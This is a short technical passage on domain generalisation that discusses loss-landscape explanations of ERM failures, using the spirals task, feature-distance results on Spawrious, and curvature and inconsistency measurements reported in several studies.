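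The spirals task comes closest to showing that a network has settled on a minimum the environments do not share, because its design rules out many alternative explanations. A network that fits the training data but performs at chance when the shortcuts are random has evidently not learned the spirals. Its near-perfect training accuracy also makes it unlikely that a well in one environment's loss outweighs a hill in another's, so the failure is more likely to be a patchwork of crossing valleys. Shahtalebi and colleagues drew a landscape in which one environment has a well where another has a hill, but it has no comparable experimental support. Their own spirals results do not provide it, because networks can reach almost zero loss on that task.

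Making environments look alike inside a network is not enough to improve accuracy. On the hard Spawrious task, Medina and colleagues measured the distance between the environments' average internal features, which was 19.1 for ERM, 3.6 for DANN and 2.8 for eX2L. Although DANN's distance was much smaller than ERM's, its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 76.8% compared with 77.4%. The distance is only a rough measure of how alike the environments look, because it also depends on the scale of the features, which can differ between networks.

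Parascandolo and colleagues did not calculate their inconsistency score for any of the networks in these experiments, and Shahtalebi and colleagues reported only accuracy. The closest measurements come from Shin and colleagues, who tracked a version of the score on PACS, and Ramé and colleagues, who compared the environments' curvatures on Colored MNIST. The curvature comparisons were squared differences, which do not show whether either environment's loss curved downward. Neither study established that ERM had stopped at a minimum of one environment's loss and a maximum of another's.
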